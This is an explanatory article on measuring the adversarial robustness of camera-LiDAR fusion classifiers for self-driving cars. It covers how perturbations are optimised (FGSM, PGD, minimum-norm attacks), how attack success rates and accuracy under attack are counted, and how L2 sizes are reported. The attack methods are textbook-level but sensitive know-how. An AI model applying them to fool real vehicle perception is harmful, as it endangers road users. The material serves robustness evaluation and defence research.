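# Measuring the adversarial robustness of multi-sensor fusion models: attack success rate, perturbation norms and robustness curves

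## What is a fused classifier, and how is it attacked?

A fused classifier is a machine-learning model that takes inputs from two or more sensors and assigns a single class label to them. The usual setting is a self-driving car, where a camera provides an image and a LiDAR (a scanner that measures distances with laser beams) provides a cloud of points in three-dimensional space. An adversarial attack is a deliberate and usually small change to one or more of the model's inputs, chosen to make the label wrong. Adversarial robustness is the degree to which the model's labels stay correct under attack.

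Most work on such attacks has dealt with models that take one kind of input, mainly images, rather than with fusion models. The US standards agency NIST (2025) lists testing the resilience of multimodal models, which combine several kinds of data, as an open challenge. *Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 500 papers, includes the fragility of fused perception among the problems the field has overlooked.

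### Why combine sensors, and where

Wang, Wu and Vorobeychik (2020), in *Towards Robust Sensor Fusion in Visual Perception*, built fused classifiers to detect whether a car was within 20 metres in the vehicle's own lane, as a stand-in for the decision whether to brake. On scenes from the KITTI driving dataset, their camera-only model was right 97.7 per cent of the time, their LiDAR-only model 89.4 per cent, and the better of two fused models built on the same image network 99.2 per cent. The gain over the camera-only model is small, amounting to one mistake instead of three on a validation set of 132 scenes.

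The better argument for fusion is that one sensor can work in conditions where another does badly. *Integrating Multi-Modal Sensors* (Wei, Qin and colleagues, 2025) compares cameras, LiDAR and radar. Cameras capture colour and fine detail but perform poorly in rain and fog. LiDAR works well at night and measures shape precisely, but it records no colour and also performs poorly in fog. Radar works in rain, fog and darkness but has coarse resolution. Engineers also hope for redundancy, so that if two sensors carry overlapping information and one fails, the model can still classify from the other.

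A designer has to choose where in the model to merge the sensors' data. Wei and colleagues describe the options as the same three operations in different orders. Here, D₁ and D₂ are the raw data from the two sensors, E extracts features (the patterns a network computes from raw data), H turns features into an output Z, and G is the merging step.

| Design | Formula | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Early fusion | Z = H(E(G(D₁, D₂))) | Merge the raw data, extract features from the result, decide |
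| Mid-level fusion | Z = H(G(E(D₁), E(D₂))) | Extract features from each sensor, merge the features, decide |
| Late fusion | Z = G(H(E(D₁)), H(E(D₂))) | Reach a separate prediction for each sensor, merge the predictions |

For early fusion, Wang and colleagues projected the LiDAR points onto the camera image, giving each pixel values for red, green, blue, depth and whether the LiDAR had measured anything there. One image network then processed all five values. For late fusion, they ran an image network and a point-cloud network side by side, joined their features end to end and trained new layers on top to make the decision.

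The table classes that second model as mid-level fusion, but papers use these labels inconsistently. *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026) also counts a model that joins features after separate encoders as late fusion. In this broader sense, late fusion covers any design that keeps the sensors separate until near the output, whether it then combines features or finished predictions. Readers comparing two papers on which type is more robust need to check how each one defines "late".

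### What makes a change adversarial

Sensors often deliver imperfect data because dirt sits on the lens, a lorry hides half a car, or electronic noise slightly changes every pixel. *Defending Multimodal Fusion Models against Single-Source Adversaries* (Yang, Lin and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes such corruptions, including occlusion, dropout and Gaussian noise, from adversarial perturbations, which are the worst changes possible within a stated limit. An attacker searches for the change that most harms a particular model, whereas corruption arises without regard to the model.

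Changes chosen by an attacker can do far more damage than random changes of the same size, and *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gives a simple account of why. A linear model multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose the input is an image of 10,000 pixels, every weight is either +0.1 or −0.1, and each pixel can change by at most 0.01. An attacker who changes every pixel by 0.01, matching the sign of each change to the sign of its weight, moves the total by 10,000 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 10. Random changes of plus or minus 0.01 mostly cancel and typically move the total by about 0.1, a hundredth as much.

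Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks, though not linear, behave linearly enough for the same thing to happen. Using changes of at most 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, they made one network misclassify 89.4 per cent of a set of handwritten digits. Training with random noise of the same maximum size barely helped, and the network still misclassified 86.2 per cent of the adversarial images. Training on adversarial images reduced the error to 17.9 per cent.

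Some papers also use "attack" for changes that are not worst-case. Zhou and colleagues' camera attacks are blurs and lens distortions, whose strength depends on a filter size or a focal length. Some imitate real ways to interfere with a camera, such as shaking its stabiliser with sound. But an attacker free to search among all changes of the same size could do at least as much harm, so we can learn little about the worst case from such results.

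### The attack as an optimisation problem

Wang and colleagues write the attack on a fused model with n sensors in a form that covers most of the cases in the literature. In slightly simplified notation, the attacker tries to

maximise L( f(x₁ + m₁·δ₁, …, xₙ + mₙ·δₙ; θ), y ) over δ₁, …, δₙ

subject to ‖δᵢ‖ₚ ≤ εᵢ for every sensor i in the set I, and δᵢ = 0 for every other sensor.

The symbols mean the following.

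- xᵢ is the clean input from sensor i. In the car example x₁ is the image and x₂ the point cloud.
- f is the model, θ its trained parameters, which the attacker leaves alone, and y the correct label.
- δᵢ is the perturbation, a number to add to each value that sensor i delivers.
- L is the loss, which grows as the model's output moves away from the correct label. The common choice for classifiers is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the correct label.
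- I is the set of sensors that the attacker can reach.
- ‖δᵢ‖ₚ is the size of the perturbation. For p = 2 it is the square root of the sum of squared changes, and for p = ∞ it is the largest change to any single value.
- εᵢ is the budget, the largest size allowed on sensor i. Each sensor needs its own, because a change to an image is a difference in pixel values and a change to a point cloud is a distance in space.
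- mᵢ is the mask, an array of ones and zeros with the same shape as the input. Multiplying by it wipes out the perturbation wherever the mask is zero, so it confines the attack to a region.

Wang and colleagues used the mask to confine the image perturbation to a sticker-sized patch on the car ahead and, in some runs, to confine the LiDAR perturbation to points inside the box around that car. The altered input must also remain valid. Pixel values must stay in range, and in their study the attack could move LiDAR points but not add or remove them. For the early-fusion model, they perturbed the three-dimensional points and let the changes carry through to the depth values, rather than changing the depth values directly.

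If I contains one sensor, the attack is a single-sensor attack, which alters one input and leaves the others clean. Yang and colleagues study this case because, they argue, physically separate sensors seldom fail together. If I contains several sensors, the attack is a joint attack.

A toy example shows how much this choice can matter. The camera and the LiDAR each output a number between 0 and 1, called c and l, and the model answers "car" whenever 3c + l − 2 is above zero. A scene with c = 0.8 and l = 0.6 scores 1.0, so the model answers "car". The attacker has a budget of 0.3 on each sensor. Lowering only the camera value reduces the score to 0.1, and lowering only the LiDAR value reduces it to 0.7, so both single-sensor attacks fail. Lowering both reduces it to −0.2, and the model no longer answers "car". The best joint attack is always at least as strong as the best single-sensor attack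 with the same budgets, because the joint attacker can leave one sensor untouched.

The attacker wants to change the label, and the loss is only a proxy for that goal. In the failed camera attack, the loss went up but the label stayed the same.

### What the attacker knows and wants

The sensors in I, the budgets and the mask define what an attacker can do. A full threat model also specifies how much the attacker knows. NIST distinguishes white-box attacks, in which the attacker has full knowledge of the system, from black-box attacks, in which the attacker has little or none but may be able to submit inputs and read the outputs. Those outputs may include the model's confidence scores or only its final labels, and the attack is harder with labels alone. In gray-box attacks, the attacker has partial knowledge, such as the architecture but not the trained parameters. White-box attacks assume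 the attacker knows a lot, but analysts run them because they come closest to the worst case.

An attacker who doesn't know the target model's internals can use a transfer attack. He trains a substitute model, runs a white-box attack on it, and feeds the resulting inputs to the target. This works because different models often make the same mistakes on the same altered inputs, though it is usually less effective than a white-box attack on the target itself. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) reports that one image classifier kept 46 per cent accuracy against the paper's strongest white-box attack and 64 per cent against black-box transfer attacks.

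Attacks also differ in their goals. An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong label, while a targeted attack must produce a specific label chosen in advance. For a yes-or-no question, the two are the same because there is only one wrong answer, but attacks can still differ in whether they try to turn a yes into a no or a no into a yes. Wang and colleagues only tried to make the model miss cars that were there.

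### Three ways to search for a perturbation

Nobody can solve the maximisation exactly for a large neural network, so in practice an attack is a search that may not find the best perturbation. White-box searches mostly use the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, which shows whether to increase or decrease each input value to raise the loss, and how strongly the loss responds to a small change.

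The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, takes a single step. The attacker computes the gradient once, keeps only its signs, and moves every input value by the full budget in the direction of its sign:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL).

For a linear two-class model like the toy above, this is the best possible attack under a limit on how much each value can change. In a deep network, the gradient changes along the way, so one long step can overshoot or go in a poor direction. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) points out that FGSM was designed to be fast rather than to produce the best result.

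Projected gradient descent (PGD) replaces the long step by many short ones:

1. Start from a random point within the budget.
2. Compute the gradient at the current altered input and take a small step, of size α, that raises the loss.
3. If the step has carried the perturbation outside the budget, move it back to the nearest allowed point. This is the projection.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a set number of times (Yang and colleagues used ten), perhaps start again from other random points, and keep the most damaging result.

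With an L2 budget, the attacker normally scales the gradient to a fixed length instead of taking signs, and the projection shrinks any perturbation that exceeds the budget. In a joint attack, the loop runs on all the attacked sensors at once, with a separate step size and projection for each. Mądry and colleagues started PGD from 100,000 random points around individual test images and found that the final loss values were close together. This result is a large part of why PGD became the standard attack. They added that it does not rule out rare, much worse perturbations that the search misses.

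FGSM and PGD are fixed-budget attacks, in which the attacker sets ε and looks for any perturbation within it that causes an error. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) contrasts them with minimum-norm attacks, which look for the smallest perturbation that causes an error. *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints* (2021) reviews several ways to do this. Some methods minimise a weighted sum of the perturbation's size and the model's remaining confidence in the right answer. Others move along the decision boundary, the border in input space where the predicted label changes, and look for the point on it nearest to the clean input. A third approach searches within a budget, as PGD does, but tightens the budget whenever the label flips, loosens it when the label flips back, and keeps the smallest perturbation that worked.

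In the toy case, the smallest successful change to the camera alone is exactly one third, which brings the score down to zero. No change to the LiDAR alone succeeds, because even a reading of zero leaves the score at 0.4. On a real network, the attacker cannot calculate these distances from a formula and has to search for them. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, stress that the distance a minimum-norm attack returns is only an upper bound on the true one, since a better search might find something smaller. With two sensors, the smallest change is also undefined until someone decides how many pixel units count as equal to a metre.

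### Four measures

Researchers report the outcome of these attacks with four main measures. The attack success rate is the share of inputs the model originally got right on which the attack reaches its goal within a given budget. Accuracy under attack is the share of all test inputs, including those the model would have got wrong anyway, that it classifies correctly under attack. The L2 perturbation size measures how much the attacker had to change the input, and is usually reported as a mean or median over many inputs. The robustness curve plots accuracy under attack against the budget, showing how quickly accuracy falls as the budget grows.

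## How are attack success rate and accuracy under attack counted?

Both measures are fractions of a test set. Suppose the set has N inputs, the model classifies C of them correctly before the attack, and R of those C are still correct afterwards. Then

clean accuracy = C / N

accuracy under attack = R / N

attack success rate (ASR) = (C − R) / C.

The first two have all inputs in the denominator, while ASR has only the initially correct ones. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, use these definitions in a study of how image resolution affects attacks, and they give the formula that links them. The share of correct answers that survive, R / C, equals 1 − ASR. Multiplying it by C / N gives R / N, so

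accuracy under attack = clean accuracy × (1 − ASR).

A model with 90 per cent clean accuracy and an ASR of 30 per cent is therefore right on 63 per cent of inputs under attack.

The formula holds for an untargeted attack, with ASR counted over initially correct inputs, as long as the attack never turns a wrong answer into a right one. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues ensured this by attacking only the inputs the model got right. A worst-case attacker also meets this condition, because they would leave an input alone if the model already misclassified it. But the formula can fail when someone alters every input in the same way and measures accuracy afterwards.

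Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, measured the formula's error. They tested 36 image classifiers on masks, corruptions and other alterations made without knowledge of the models. Some of the altered datasets came without clean originals, so they estimated ASR from the fall in accuracy relative to a similar clean dataset. For 19 attacks they had both versions, so they checked the estimate against a direct count. The estimate was 3.09 percentage points too low on average, because the models classified some images correctly only after the alteration.

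Suppose a model gets 900 of 1,000 inputs right, and an attack makes it get 450 of these wrong but accidentally corrects 20 of the other 100. The direct count gives an ASR of 450/900, or 50 per cent. Accuracy falls from 90 to 47 per cent, and calculating ASR from this drop would give 43/90, or 47.8 per cent.

### Why the two measures can rank models differently

Suppose two fused classifiers face the same attack on the same 1,000 inputs. Model A classifies 950 correctly before the attack and 475 after it. Model B classifies 800 correctly before and 440 after. The attack succeeds on 475 of A's 950 correct inputs, or 50 per cent, and on 360 of B's 800, or 45 per cent, so B is more robust by ASR. But A is better by accuracy under attack, because it classifies 47.5 per cent of all inputs correctly, compared with 44 per cent for B.

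A is the better choice for someone who needs a model to give the right answer as often as possible under attack. Someone studying the attack may instead want to know how likely it is to turn a correct prediction into a wrong one, and B does better on that measure. B also had fewer correct predictions for the attack to change, since it got 150 more inputs wrong than A without an attack.

This also happens with real models. RobustBench, a public leaderboard of image classifiers built to resist attacks, ranks them by accuracy under the strongest known attack. The sixth-placed model for CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images in ten classes, has 95.19 per cent clean accuracy and 69.71 per cent accuracy under attack. The seventh has 93.24 per cent clean accuracy and 68.94 per cent under attack. By the formula above, their success rates are about 26.8 and 26.1 per cent, so ranking by ASR would swap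 them.

Researchers disagree about which measure to prefer. *RobustBlack* (2024), a study of black-box attacks on defended models, uses ASR because accuracy under attack partly reflects how good the model was to begin with. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) reports clean accuracy and accuracy under attack separately, arguing that any single score would hide information. He found that models trained to resist attacks had lower clean accuracy than ordinary models of the same or a similar architecture, by an average of 3.5 to 17.5 points across four combinations of dataset and budget. With gaps this large, ASR on its own can make a poor classifier look good. Reporting clean accuracy alongside either of the other measures avoids this problem, because readers can calculate the missing one.

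### One name, several denominators

Papers also use "attack success rate" for different fractions. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) divides by all inputs and counts every input that the model misclassifies after the attack, including those it got wrong from the start. Under this definition, ASR is 1 minus accuracy under attack. In the example it is 52.5 per cent for A and 56 per cent for B, so two papers using different definitions of "attack success rate" could rank the models in opposite orders.

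| Measure | Model A | Model B | Better model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 95% | 80% | A |
| Accuracy under attack | 47.5% | 44% | A |
| ASR over initially correct inputs | 50% | 45% | B |
| ASR over all inputs, initial errors included | 52.5% | 56% | A |
| Spoiled predictions as a share of all inputs | 47.5% | 36% | B |

Recent papers commonly calculate attack success rate only over inputs the model classified correctly before the attack. *SoundBreak* (2026), which attacks the audio input of models that combine three kinds of data, does this to keep the model's ordinary mistakes from inflating the rate. *SAIPAS* (2025), on attacks against radar image classifiers, uses the same fraction but calls it the fooling rate and averages it over classes.

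Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) noted in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, a set of guidelines for testing defences, that some papers count any change of label as a success, even if the original answer was wrong. By that rule, an attack that accidentally corrects a mistake also counts as a success.

Readers can't always tell which denominator a paper used. In *Adversarial Attack and Defense for LoRa Device Identification and Authentication*, Sagduyu and Erpek (2024) define attack success as the probability that their radio signal classifier misclassifies an input. For one defended model, they report 0.29 per cent attack success and 96.02 per cent clean accuracy. But a model that misclassifies 3.98 per cent of clean inputs should misclassify at least that share under a competent attack. Either the count leaves out the initial errors, contrary to the definition, or the attack corrected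 most of them.

Even when two papers both divide by the number of initially correct inputs, those inputs differ from model to model. *Toward a Generalized Defense Across Sparse, Continuous, and Structured Parameter Attacks* (2026) computes ASR on each model's own correct subset to make defences with different clean accuracies comparable. This excludes the initial errors, but it also means that the models are tested on different inputs. A stronger model is tested on difficult inputs that are left out for a weaker model because it got them wrong before the attack.

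Suppose all 800 inputs that B initially got right are among A's 950. If the attack spoiled all 150 of the inputs that only A got right, then it spoiled 325 of the 800 shared inputs for A, or 40.6 per cent, which is better than B's 45 per cent. If it spoiled none of those 150, A's rate on the shared inputs is 475/800, or 59.4 per cent. The published percentages fit both cases. Researchers can distinguish them by also reporting ASR on the inputs that all the compared models got right.

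### What counts as one attack

An attacker often makes several attempts on the same input, so *DecisionRobust* (2026), a benchmark of attacks on models that make decisions from text and images, reports two rates. The sample-level rate counts an input as broken if any attempt on it works, while the candidate-level rate counts every attempt separately. If an attacker makes ten attempts on each of 100 inputs and exactly one attempt per input works, the sample-level rate is 100 per cent and the candidate-level rate is 10 per cent.

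Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) show in *Comparison requires valid measurement* how unequal numbers of tries can distort a comparison. They examined a study of attacks on language models that reported 89 per cent success for its own method and 31 per cent for a rival. The study had allowed its own method 392 tries per request but the rival only one. A method that works 1 per cent of the time on each try has a 98 per cent chance of working at least once in 392 tries. Chouldechova and colleagues also found that papers often define ASR ambiguously and leave its computation out of their published code.

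Counting the best of several attempts makes sense when measuring robustness, because an attacker needs only one to work. Each model being compared must then face the same number of attempts. Carlini and colleagues recommend combining different attacks in the same way, taking the most harmful result for each input rather than the results of the attack with the best average. Suppose a camera attack succeeds on 40 of 100 scenes and a LiDAR attack succeeds on 30, with 10 scenes in both groups. An attacker who can choose which sensor to attack in each scene succeeds on 60.

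### Targeted and untargeted rates

Every targeted success also counts as an untargeted one, but many untargeted successes don't produce the label a targeted attacker would have chosen. *DecisionRobust* therefore reports "flip" and "target" rates separately, and *ImageNet-Patch* (2022), a dataset for testing classifiers against printed patches, lists the rate of reaching the target label separately from accuracy under attack.

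*Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) tested 18 image classifiers on a common set of 1,000 images. The single-step FGSM attack, when aimed at a randomly chosen label, succeeded less than 3 per cent of the time at every setting, and a larger budget lowered the rate further. An iterative version needed only ten steps to hit the target at a high rate on all the models. A low targeted success rate for FGSM is therefore weak evidence that a model is robust.

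The formula linking the measures also fails for targeted rates. Suppose a model gets 900 of 1,000 inputs right, and an attack then makes it give the target label for 270 of these and some other wrong label for 360. The targeted ASR is 30 per cent, so the formula gives 63 per cent accuracy under attack. Only 270 inputs are still correct, so the actual accuracy is 27 per cent.

An attacker who only wants to cause an error can still target specific labels. In theory, causing any error is easier than causing a specific one, but Carlini and colleagues point out that trying each wrong label in turn sometimes works better than one untargeted run. Scionis and colleagues count any wrong label as a success in such runs, even if it wasn't the target. "Targeted" may therefore describe either how the attacker searched or what counted as success, and only the second changes what the success rate means.

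A success criterion can also require the wrong label's score to exceed every other label's by a margin. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* reports that requiring a large margin brought the success rate on one small network close to zero, even though that network was among the easiest to fool with small changes. Networks produce raw scores on different scales, so the same margin is harder to reach on some than on others.

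### Guessing and unequal classes

The number of classes affects what a given accuracy means. Carlini and colleagues note that an attacker who may change every pixel by half its range can turn any image solid grey, so the model can only guess. If the classes are equally common, a guess is right half the time with 2 classes and 1 per cent of the time with 100. The attack's ASR, the share of initially correct answers it spoils, would therefore be about 50 per cent with 2 classes and 99 per cent with 100.

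An accuracy of 50 per cent under attack is no better than random guessing for a two-class model, but far better than guessing for a 100-class model. Accuracy can also fall below the level of guessing, because an attacker who knows the model can steer it towards wrong answers. This may reduce accuracy to zero, even with two classes.

Attack success rates can differ a lot between tasks, even with the same defence method and the same limit on the change to each pixel. In Bunzel's figures, the most robust model for CIFAR-10, which has 10 classes, drops from 93.6 per cent clean accuracy to 75.28 per cent under attack, a success rate of about 20 per cent. The best model for CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, drops from 75.13 to 44.78 per cent, a success rate of about 40 per cent. CIFAR-100 is harder even without an attacker and has more possible wrong labels, so the higher rate doesn't show that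 the defence is worse.

The overall attack success rate also depends on the share of inputs in each class. *Extending XReason* (2025) attacked a model that labels network traffic as normal or malicious, and changed the label of 2,821 of 8,853 inputs, or 31.86 per cent. The attack changed 66.84 per cent of the "malicious" labels but only 13.41 per cent of the "normal" ones. If these two rates stayed the same and the model labelled 90 per cent of the traffic normal, the overall rate would be about 19 per cent. With equal groups, it would be about 40 per cent. Averaging the rates over classes, as *SAIPAS* does, removes this dependence, though an average can still hide a very weak class.

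Some studies attack only one class. In malware detection, for example, a defender may care about malicious programs that pass as harmless but not about the reverse. Similarly, Wang and colleagues attacked only scenes with a car in front. A one-class rate suits this purpose, but a useless model can get a perfect score. A model that labels every scene "car" would brake on an empty road, yet its ASR is zero because no attacker can make it miss a car. Researchers who report a one-class rate should therefore also report clean accuracy on the other class, which would be zero for this model.

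### How much could chance explain?

A success rate from a limited number of inputs is only an estimate of the rate on all the inputs the researcher cares about. For k successes in n independent attempts, let p = k/n. An approximate 95 per cent confidence interval is

p ± 1.96 × √( p(1 − p) / n ).

*Cross-Modal Phantom* (2026) used fake objects to deceive a system with a camera and a LiDAR, and succeeded in 342 of 400 attempts, or 85.5 per cent. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 82 to 89 per cent. Fake vehicles worked in 176 of 200 attempts, or 88 per cent, which leaves 166 of 200, or 83 per cent, for the other kind of object. The interval for the five-point difference runs from about −2 to 12 points, so the results don't establish that vehicles were easier to fake. Both intervals assume independent attempts, so the true uncertainty is larger if many attempts reuse the same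 scene.

When no attempt succeeds, the formula fails because it gives an interval of zero width. An upper limit can instead be set at the success rate q for which n attempts would have a 5 per cent chance of all failing. Solving (1 − q)ⁿ = 0.05 gives q ≈ 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 0 successes in 66 attempts, the true rate could still be as high as about 4.5 per cent. Bringing this limit below 1 per cent takes about 300 attempts without a success. The limit applies only to the attack that was run, and a better attack might succeed more often.

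When two models are tested on the same inputs, a paired comparison is usually more informative than a separate confidence interval for each. Under attack, model A gets 475 inputs right and model B gets 440. That difference comes entirely from the inputs where only one model is right, so McNemar's test ignores the rest. The test gives the probability of a split at least as uneven as the observed one if each model were equally likely to be the one that is right.

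Suppose A alone is right on 60 inputs and B alone on 25. Chance would produce a split at least this uneven less than once in a thousand times. If A alone is right on 300 and B alone on 265, the difference is still 35, but chance would produce a split at least this uneven about 15 per cent of the time. To compare attack success rates this way, researchers have to use only the inputs that both models got right before the attack, since otherwise some inputs would count for one model and not the other.

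The sixth and seventh models on RobustBench's list differ by 0.77 percentage points in accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images. If the two results were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the difference would run from about −0.5 to 2 points. Only an image-by-image comparison could show whether sampling error explains their order.

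## What does the L2 size of a perturbation measure?

The L2 size of a perturbation is the straight-line distance between the clean input and the altered one, if we treat each input as a point with one coordinate per value. It is one of four common measures of size. We write r₁, r₂, … for the changes to the individual values from one sensor, and d for the number of values, which is three per pixel for a colour image.

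- L0 is the number of values that change at all.
- L1 is the sum of the absolute changes, |r₁| + |r₂| + …
- L2 is √(r₁² + r₂² + …).
- L∞ is the largest absolute change to any single value.

L0 is not strictly a norm, because doubling a perturbation leaves its L0 unchanged, but people call it one anyway. Here are three perturbations of an input with four values.

| Changes | L0 | L1 | L2 | L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
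| One large: (0.6, 0, 0, 0) | 1 | 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Four equal: (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25) | 4 | 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Mixed: (0.4, 0.05, 0.05, 0) | 3 | 0.5 | 0.41 | 0.40 |

The perturbations rank differently under each norm. The single large change is the smallest by L0 and the largest by L2 and L∞. Because L2 squares the changes, one change of 0.2 counts as much as four changes of 0.1.

The norm also determines what the best attack looks like. Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020), in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, prove a formula for linear models. If the score is s and the weights are w, the smallest Lp perturbation that brings the score to zero has size |s| / ‖w‖q, where 1/p + 1/q = 1. Take the toy car detector with the score 3c + l − 2, which gave a clean scene 1.0. Under L1 the smallest perturbation is 1/3, all of it on the camera. Under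 L2 it is 1/√10, or about 0.32, and lowers the camera value by 0.3 and the LiDAR value by 0.1. Under L∞ it is 1/4, and lowers both by 0.25. (Adding the two sensors' changes together works here only because both are plain numbers between 0 and 1.)

### Robust in one norm, weak in another

A claim that a model is robust needs to specify the norm, because models rank differently under different norms. Scionis and colleagues ran minimum-norm attacks in all four norms on 20 CIFAR-10 classifiers with defences, and ranked the classifiers by their whole robustness curves. The best model under L∞ came 16th under L2, and the best under L2 came 12th under L∞. At the usual budgets, the best L∞ model kept 66.7 per cent accuracy against L∞ changes of 8/255 and 62.7 per cent against L2 changes of 0.5. The best L2 model kept 44.0 and 77.1 per cent respectively. Each of these two models came first under the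 norm that its developers had trained it to resist. Training against several norms at once did not guarantee a high rank, as a model trained on L1, L2 and L∞ attacks together came 7th under L2 and 15th under L∞.

Attacks of the same size in one norm can still look very different. Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026), in *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, took attacks with an L1 budget, which tend to make large changes to a few values, and capped the change to each value. Across 18 combinations of attack, ordinary model and dataset, a cap of 32/255 or less preserved a median of 97 per cent of the attacks' success, while the largest single change typically fell by 80 per cent. They measure how spread out a perturbation is by dividing the square of its L1 norm by the square of its L2 norm. This ratio is 1 for the single large change in the table, 4 for the four equal changes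 and about 1.5 for the mixed one. In their experiments, the cap nearly tripled the ratio. Results were less uniform for models trained to resist attacks.

Researchers can also use norms where p is not a whole number. In *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary Lp Norms in Adversarial Attacks*, Duhme, Eilers and Jiang (2026) tried values of p from 1 to 2 on nine network architectures and four datasets. Because L1 and L2 budgets have no common scale, they set each budget at the level that cut a model's accuracy to a third of its clean value. They then measured how sparse the perturbations were (whether a few values carried most of the change) and how smooth (whether neighbouring pixels changed by similar amounts). The best compromise was usually a p between 1.3 and 1.5. This is useful to someone who wants an attack with both properties, but it is a weaker reason to drop L2 from robustness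 tests, because Duhme et al. did not check whether people notice the difference.

### Why L2 grows with the number of values

If an attacker changes every value in an input by 8/255, the L2 size of the perturbation is (8/255) × √d, where d is the number of values. A 32×32 colour image has 3,072 values, so the L2 size is about 1.7. For a 224×224 colour image, which has 150,528 values, it is about 12.2, even though each value changes by the same amount.

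A fixed L2 size allows less change per pixel, on average, as images get larger. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, note that an L2 size of 1.0 is enough to change one pixel by 255 brightness steps, ten by 80, a hundred by 25 or a thousand by 8. Spread evenly over a 224×224 image, it comes to less than one step per value. They also remark that guaranteeing a given L2 radius is less impressive at 224×224 than at 56×56. For example, if a 56×56 image is enlarged by copying each pixel into a 4×4 block, any change to the small image now covers 16 times as many values, so its L2 size is four times as large, though the picture shows the same thing.

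The usual fix is to divide L2 by √d, which gives the root-mean-square change per value. In the example above, this is 8/255 at both resolutions. The standard L2 budget is 0.5 for CIFAR-10 and 3.0 for ImageNet, a dataset of larger photographs. Although the ImageNet budget is six times as large, it allows a slightly smaller root-mean-square change per value, about 2.0/255 at 224×224 compared with about 2.3/255 for CIFAR-10.

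But the per-value figure doesn't show how the change is spread. Changing one value of a 32×32 image from zero to full brightness gives the same root-mean-square as changing all 3,072 values by about 4.6/255. Matching the per-value size also doesn't make tests at different resolutions equally hard. Many tiny changes add up, as in Goodfellow and colleagues' linear argument, so an attacker with more values to change can often move the score further.

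Papers also divide L2 by different quantities. *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness with Expected Viable Performance* (McCoppin, Dawson et al., 2023) describes a robustness metric, ARA, that divides L2 by the square root of the number of pixels in the attack rather than in the image. If a patch changes 100 of an image's 3,072 values by 0.5 each, its L2 size is 5.0. Dividing by the square root of the number of values gives 0.09 for the whole image but 0.5 for the changed values alone. Counting pixels instead of colour values changes the result by another factor of √3.

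Whether a given L2 perturbation is small depends on the dataset as well as the resolution. Risse and colleagues found that the smallest L2 distance between two images of different classes was 3.61 in CIFAR-10 but only 0.90 in a set of German traffic signs. With a budget of at least 0.45, an attacker could move the two closest signs to the same midpoint, where any classifier must be wrong about one of them. A budget of 0.45 is unremarkable on CIFAR-10. Both datasets use 32×32 colour images, so dividing by √d would not reveal the difference.

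### Raw or standardised inputs

Many networks standardise an image before processing it, by subtracting each colour channel's mean and dividing by that channel's standard deviation. If every channel's standard deviation is 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, a raw L2 of 0.5 becomes 2.0 after standardisation. If a paper reports an L2 budget of 2.0 without naming the scale, the raw budget could be 0.5, which is fairly ordinary, or 2.0, which is four times as large.

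When the channels have different standard deviations, no single factor converts standardised L2 into raw L2. A standardised change of 1 might be a raw change of 0.2 in the red channel and 0.3 in the blue, so a limit on the standardised L2 lets the attacker change blue more. Cohen and colleagues avoided this by reporting L2 in the original image coordinates. Their defence classifies noisy copies of each input, so they added the noise before standardising. Shirian and colleagues also measured everything on raw values from 0 to 1. This convention is better because the same limit then allows the same size of change to the actual image, even when two models use different preprocessing.

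### A setting or a result

A reported L2 can mean two quite different things, depending on whether it comes from a fixed-budget or a minimum-norm attack. (Dong, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness*, call the resulting perturbations "constrained" and "optimized".)

In a fixed-budget attack, the researcher chooses the L2 limit beforehand. PGD's objective does not penalise larger perturbations within that limit, so their size tends to be close to it. Two models attacked with a limit of 0.5 can both show a mean perturbation near 0.5, even if one keeps 70 per cent accuracy and the other keeps 10 per cent. The mean size is therefore almost useless for comparing the models, and accuracy under attack is the measure to use.

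In a minimum-norm attack, the L2 size of the perturbation is the outcome being measured. With no limit on size, the attack should succeed on every input, so Carlini and colleagues advise reporting the distance rather than the success rate. A larger distance means a more robust model. McCoppin and colleagues state this correctly but, a few sentences later, mistakenly call the average minimum distance "inversely related to robustness". The confusion may come partly from papers on new attacks, where a smaller distance means a better attack. *Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation* (2019), for example, scores attacks by the median size of the perturbations they find.

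This number therefore depends on both the model and the attack, so the choice of attack can change which model appears more robust. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019) reports average L2 sizes for two defended classifiers of handwritten digits. With DeepFool, an older and quicker attack, the average was 4.95 for the model trained against L∞ attacks and 3.10 for the one trained against L2 attacks. With the paper's own attack, FAB, the averages were 1.12 and 2.24. Judged by DeepFool alone, the model trained against L∞ attacks would wrongly have appeared more robust to L2 changes.

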